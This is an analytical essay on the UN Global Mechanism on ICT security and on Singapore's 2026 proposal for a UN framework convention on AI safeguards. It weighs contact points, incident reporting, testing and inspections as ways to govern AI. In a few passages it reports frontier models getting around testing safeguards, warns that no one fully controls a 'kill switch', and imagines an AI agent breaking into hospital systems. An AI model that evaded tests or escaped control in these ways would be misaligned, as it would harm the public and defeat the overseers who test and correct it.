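The first meeting, on 30 and 31 March 2026, ended without an agenda. Delegates made Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, chair for 2026 and 2027, though Russia objected to how the UN's disarmament office had handled her nomination. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes how Iran and Russia then disputed the wording of one agenda item, while the EU and Canada refused to reopen it. Russia also insisted that all members approve the people who would run the thematic groups, whereas López proposed to appoint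 them after consultations.

López resolved both problems by the first plenary, which ran from 20 to 24 July. Delegates adopted a two-year agenda, and she confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the first thematic group and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the second. Nicaragua and Venezuela still wanted a formal election or explicit consensus, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Both groups are starting with critical infrastructure. The first will discuss how new threats and technologies affect it, and the second will discuss the basic skills and institutions that states need to protect it. The results so far are almost entirely procedural because the groups are not due to hold their first meetings until 7 to 11 December 2026.

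The worst dispute of 2025 was over the participation of companies, universities and civil society groups. Chile and Canada proposed that a government objecting to an organisation should have to give detailed written reasons, and that a majority vote could overrule the objection. Their proposal had the backing of 42 states, but Russia, China, Iran and the African and Arab Groups wanted to keep each state's right to object. Gafoor's compromise kept that right and made giving reasons voluntary, but required the chair to hold consultations for up to three months. The chair can then propose admitting the organisation only if there is consensus, so a single government can still keep it out.

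López consulted the eight governments that had raised objections but could not persuade them to admit anyone. According to speakers quoted in the UN transcript of the opening day, those governments had blocked 50 organisations from the plenary, 43 of them at Russia's request. The Netherlands said 92 organisations had applied, while the EU said 70. The Dutch figure fits better with Switzerland's remark that Russia had blocked almost half of the applicants.

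One of the excluded organisations was the EU Institute for Security Studies, which had run training and published research for the talks. Russia said the groups it rejected spread politicised accusations about cyberattacks, and complained that other states had blocked Russian organisations. Canada and Switzerland say the objections do not apply to the informal thematic groups. Iran argued in March that the same rules cover the thematic groups too, so the dispute may return at the December meetings.

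These early fights may matter for a long time. *From launch to delivery*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, points out that the working methods states choose now will become part of a permanent forum's institutional memory.

### Agreement on a text and changes in conduct

Gafoor told the July 2025 session that when states talk in a spirit of cooperation and are flexible enough to compromise, "consensus is possible, progress is possible". Balakrishnan's case for putting the UN at the centre depends on this being true. Gafoor's wording makes the claim almost true by definition, since states willing to compromise can usually agree on something. Better evidence for it is that the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel all let the same report pass, and a year later were still meeting in the forum it created.

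States agreed most easily on practical tools and procedures, and least on what the law forbids. The report therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that rivals can agree to keep talking and to exchange contact details. It does not show that they can agree to limit their own cyber operations.

There is even less evidence that the agreements have changed those operations. In the same report, states wrote that threats had "intensified and evolved significantly" and called the continuing increase in malicious incidents a very disturbing trend. Shanmugam disclosed the UNC3886 attacks on Singapore only a week after the adoption. This does not prove that the framework has failed. Conduct might have been worse without it, and some of the attackers are criminals whom no government directs. But the final report does not give the Global Mechanism the power to investigate an incident or decide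 whether a state has broken a norm.

The clearest changes are in the diplomacy. Australia calculated that women made about a third of the interventions when the group began and 53 per cent at its last session, and several delegations credited a fellowship that brings women diplomats to the talks. Tonga, speaking for the Pacific islands, said the process had led governments in the region to strengthen their defences and work out common positions. That is a gain for states that had no seat in most of the earlier expert groups, even if the governments with the most capable hackers have changed nothing.

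## From cyber rules to AI rules

Balakrishnan recommended the OEWG as a source of lessons for AI two years before the group finished. He raised the idea of a UN treaty on digital technology in even earlier speeches, though at first it had nothing to do with safety.

### Five years of speeches

In September 2021 he told the General Assembly that states needed to discuss a global framework for the digital revolution. His *National Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2021) offered three options without choosing between them: the Global Digital Compact that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed, a UN convention on using digital technology to support sustainable development, or a set of agreed norms and principles. His main concern was access. Some 3.8 billion people were still offline, and he did not want a few to monopolise data. The speech did not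 mention AI. He also said that governments had to involve companies, a point he returned to in 2026.

By September 2023 AI had become a main theme. In *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System* (2023), he warned that AI-enabled weapons would leave leaders less time to decide and so make unintended wars more likely. He wanted a global dialogue on overseeing such systems, starting at the UN. He was "optimistic" that the UN could establish norms for new technologies, and said the OEWG's steady progress offered "some useful lessons" for AI, without saying what they were. The same speech contained better evidence for his optimism, a new treaty on marine life in the high seas that he had signed that week. Rena Lee, a Singaporean diplomat, had steered the negotiations, and the treaty is legally binding, unlike anything the OEWG produced.

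A year later, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, the first of his 2021 options. He welcomed it in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's National Statement* (2024) and mentioned an AI guide for small states that Singapore had produced with Rwanda.

He said more about military AI in his *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025), delivered to the Security Council on 25 September. He said that armed forces already leave some firing decisions to AI because people cannot deal with so many targets quickly enough. He also worried about deterrence, which for eighty years had assumed a human opponent with inhibitions and "an instinctive value for life". If governments hand strategic decisions to machines, that assumption fails, possibly even for nuclear weapons. Drawing partly on cyber diplomacy, he wanted the Council to serve as a platform for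 confidence-building, and thought it might have to coordinate the response if an AI incident led states to misread one another.

Balakrishnan was much gloomier in April 2026, when he told security officials in Singapore that rivalry and distrust were preventing states from agreeing on guardrails, and that the world would be "in this danger zone for many years to come". He mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had reportedly judged too dangerous to release to the public. He hoped this was hype but suspected it was not.

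So his optimistic forecast of 2023 did not last. He still cited the OEWG's consensus as an example in the April speech and again in October. The two positions are compatible, because the OEWG reached consensus partly by leaving out what states could not agree on. But five months after saying that states could not agree on guardrails, he asked them to consider a treaty.

### The idea of a framework convention

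On 26 September 2026, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that making rules for AI was the "most urgent frontier", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026). Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of his proposal. Balakrishnan urged states to "explore all options", including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", which is weaker than the headline suggests, and he tabled no treaty text. The day before, at the Asia Society in New York, he had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?"

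He gave three reasons for concern, which he described differently at each event.

| Risk | Asia Society, 25 September | General Assembly, 26 September | Singapore International Cyber Week, 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI agents | Autonomous systems | Increasingly autonomous systems |
| Misuse | Biological or chemical weapons | Weapons of mass destruction | Scams and ransomware |
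| Disruption | Damage to public trust and debate | Political and socio-economic disruption | Economic disruption, inequality and division |

At the General Assembly, he called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. These measures would help most with loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse, but would do little about inequality, which depends on how people use AI systems that work as intended. He left the hardest details open, including who would run the tests, which models they would cover and what would happen to a model that failed.

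His Asia Society remarks make the third safeguard look less reliable. According to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), he said that anyone, even the system's creator, who claims "absolute control of the kill switch is fooling you". If he is right, a state cannot count on stopping a dangerous system after its release, so the testing and limits matter more.

Balakrishnan insisted that humans must stay in charge, and asked whether people would want an AI's finger on the nuclear button. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had written four days earlier that AI must always remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Balakrishnan also reused the fast car analogy from his 2025 address, adding traffic lights, insurance and seat belts.

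### What he would borrow from existing treaties and agencies

Garekar compares the idea with the UN climate convention. In 1992 states agreed on a broad aim and set up a regular conference, and they added more specific commitments in Kyoto in 1997 and Paris in 2015. Under an AI convention, states might first promise to have powerful models tested and to report dangerous incidents, then decide in later protocols which models count and what tests they must pass. Governments that disagree about the details could still join at the start, but the first treaty might contain very little.

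Balakrishnan was less specific, citing the climate and law of the sea agreements at the Asia Society only as examples of difficult but necessary negotiations. The two agreements are quite different models. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a detailed package that states negotiated from 1973 to 1982, and it includes compulsory procedures for many disputes. In 2021 he had praised it for providing a peaceful way to settle disputes. Dispute settlement is probably the feature most worth borrowing, because the UN cyber framework has no body that can decide whether a state has broken a norm.

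At the General Assembly he also said that AI may need an international institution to set common technical standards, and named two existing agencies. One, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), coordinates radio frequencies and sets telecommunications standards. States have a selfish reason to follow them, since equipment that ignores them may cause interference or fail to connect. They don't have the same reason to follow AI safety standards, because an unsafe model can work well with everyone else's systems.

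The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards too, but it is better known for its inspectors, who check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Balakrishnan referred to standards and did not ask for inspectors. Their work would be hard to reproduce exactly for AI, because they can measure uranium, whereas anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. Inspectors could more easily check the large data centres where companies train frontier models, provided host governments let them in.

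### Which parts of the cyber framework carry over

Contact points carry over fairly well to AI. If an AI agent running in one country starts breaking into hospital computer systems in another, the victim's government needs to know whom to call, and the UN's cyber directory might already list the right contact. But the official who answers may not be able to stop the agent, while the company that runs the model might, so a useful AI directory would have to include companies.

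Exchanging information about incidents is harder. The victim of a cyberattack usually has some evidence once it notices the attack. If a model gets around its safeguards during testing, there may be no outside victim, and only the developer will know. A voluntary exchange between governments would miss such cases unless developers reported them. Singapore has started asking developers for this directly. On 13 October 2026 Shanmugam said that Singapore and several other countries had approached frontier AI companies for more transparency and cooperation on threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). The Straits Times has since reported that OpenAI backs Singapore's call for transparency about AI incidents.

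Capacity-building carries over most easily from cyber to AI, and Singapore's guide for small states is an early example. Balakrishnan told the Asia Society that Southeast Asia was unlikely to compete in building frontier models but could excel at using them. Training can help officials use a model well, but they also need the developer's cooperation to test it thoroughly before its release.

The norms fit AI least well because they cover what states do to one another. Every state has something to gain from restraint in cyberspace, since all have networks that others could attack. Frontier AI, however, comes from a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. The closest cyber norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. An AI version might be that governments should act when they learn that a developer in their territory is about to release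 a dangerous system. The United States and China would then have to do nearly all the work, while most other states would only benefit.

Existing international law has a similar gap. The rules on force, intervention and sovereignty apply to a state that uses AI to attack another state's port much as they would to any other cyber operation. But if a private company loses control of an AI system and the system shuts down the port, the victim may struggle to show that any state was responsible. The cyber framework is least useful for loss of control, the risk Balakrishnan ranked first.

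### A compact with the companies

At Singapore International Cyber Week on 15 October 2026, Balakrishnan responded to the problem of private developers by calling for "a new compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community" (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). The partners would frankly assess the risks together and develop common norms and guardrails. He also wanted small and developing states to help write the rules.

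Balakrishnan compared technology companies to the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies, made treaties and ruled territory. The British company was also central to founding Singapore as a free port. He said he was not equating today's companies with them, and hoped they were not the same. He argued that boardroom decisions about access, deployment and safeguards now affect the security of countries that have no say in them.

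The comparison describes the problem well but points to a different solution. Britain's Parliament began regulating its East India Company in the 1770s, and the Crown took over the company's rule in India in 1858. The company's home government brought it under control, and the people the company ruled had no part in the decision. If AI companies follow that pattern, Washington and Beijing will matter far more than a compact that includes everyone.

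It is also unclear what would make a company keep to the compact, or how the compact would fit with a convention among states. Companies have some reason to cooperate because they want customers and the trust of governments. Anthropic has agreed to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety and security, according to another Straits Times report. But such agreements depend on the company's continued consent.

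The UN's own practice is another obstacle. In the Global Mechanism, a single government can keep a company or civil society group out of the plenary. If states copied that rule for AI, one objection could exclude a developer whose cooperation the compact needs.

### The speed of talks and the speed of AI

The UN took 17 years to get from its first resolution on ICT security to the 11 norms. Even the contact directory, which hardly anyone opposed, took two years from agreement in principle to launch. The UN's work on AI has not been much faster. Guterres was setting up an advisory body in September 2023, and in February 2026 he announced the 40 experts on a new scientific panel, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). The panel's job is to give policymakers evidence, so negotiating rules is a separate task.

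AI companies release new models faster than states negotiate treaties. In November 2026, seven months after Balakrishnan warned about Mythos, Anthropic introduced a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. A treaty that named particular models or tests would be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it.

A framework convention could reduce this problem if states put the principles in the treaty and let experts update the tests. The ozone treaties are an encouraging precedent. States agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and on binding limits in Montreal only two years later. The parties can tighten those limits without negotiating a new treaty. But conditions were unusually good, because the United States supported the limits and industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals. Progress under the climate convention, which followed the same design, has been much slower.

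### The absence of the United States and China

American opposition is the most obvious obstacle. At the September 2025 Security Council debate where Balakrishnan spoke, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later, Guterres warned about the risks of AI after President Trump had played them down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

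Other governments have moved closer to Balakrishnan's position. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warns that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards. The signatories want mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Leaders of 20 countries had joined at publication, and Singapore joined that week. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

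The declaration is firmer on oversight than Balakrishnan's speech, because its signatories asked for binding rules while he asked states to explore a convention. The declaration itself is not binding. In his General Assembly speech, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework for AI.

Balakrishnan tells the great powers that they need rules too. He told the General Assembly that hard power alone cannot secure supply chains, stop pandemics or stabilise the climate. He thinks smaller arrangements can complement universal rules but cannot replace them. At the Asia Society, however, he had welcomed the discussion of AI between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. He accepted that the guardrails emerging from it looked thin, but said "you need to start somewhere."

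Speaking about trade at the General Assembly, he described another way to start. Where broad agreement is not yet possible, willing countries can cooperate first, admit more members over time and eventually bring their arrangements into the global system. The Finnish-Norwegian group could do this for AI. Its members could require tests before companies sell frontier models in their markets, which would give them some influence over American and Chinese developers. But the members could not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it in its own country.

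A treaty can be useful even when a major power stays out. The United States has never joined the law of the sea convention but accepts much of it as customary law. It has a large navy and strong reasons to want open sea lanes. It is harder to see why either leading AI power would accept limits on its developers under a treaty it had refused to join. A convention without them could help its members prepare for AI risks, but it would not cover most frontier AI development.

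### Halting, slowing and testing

In 2026 some of the people building AI asked for ways to control its pace as well as safeguards. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

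Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives for companies that already have frontier models. At the Asia Society, he said he thought the United States was perhaps six months ahead in that rivalry, and that China, which had missed the industrial revolution and suffered more than a century of humiliation, had no intention of missing this one.

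Balakrishnan may well be right about a halt, but the letter and Amodei asked for something else. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This is close to Balakrishnan's call for rigorous testing before deployment, which would also delay some releases. Balakrishnan told the Asia Society that he did not believe in "just putting the brakes on AI" either, but testing is a weak safeguard if it can never delay a model. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should also slow development inside the companies, before there is a product to test.

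His reason for rejecting a halt also counts against his own proposal for strict tests. If rivalry and money make a halt impossible, they will also make governments reluctant to accept tests that might set their companies back against rivals. The best reply is that tests require a smaller sacrifice, since competitors can all keep developing while they meet the same standard. But that works only if each side can check that the other is running the tests, which again raises the question of inspections.

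On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Balakrishnan had asked states to explore the options, and Guterres has now given them a deadline. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold states to that deadline.
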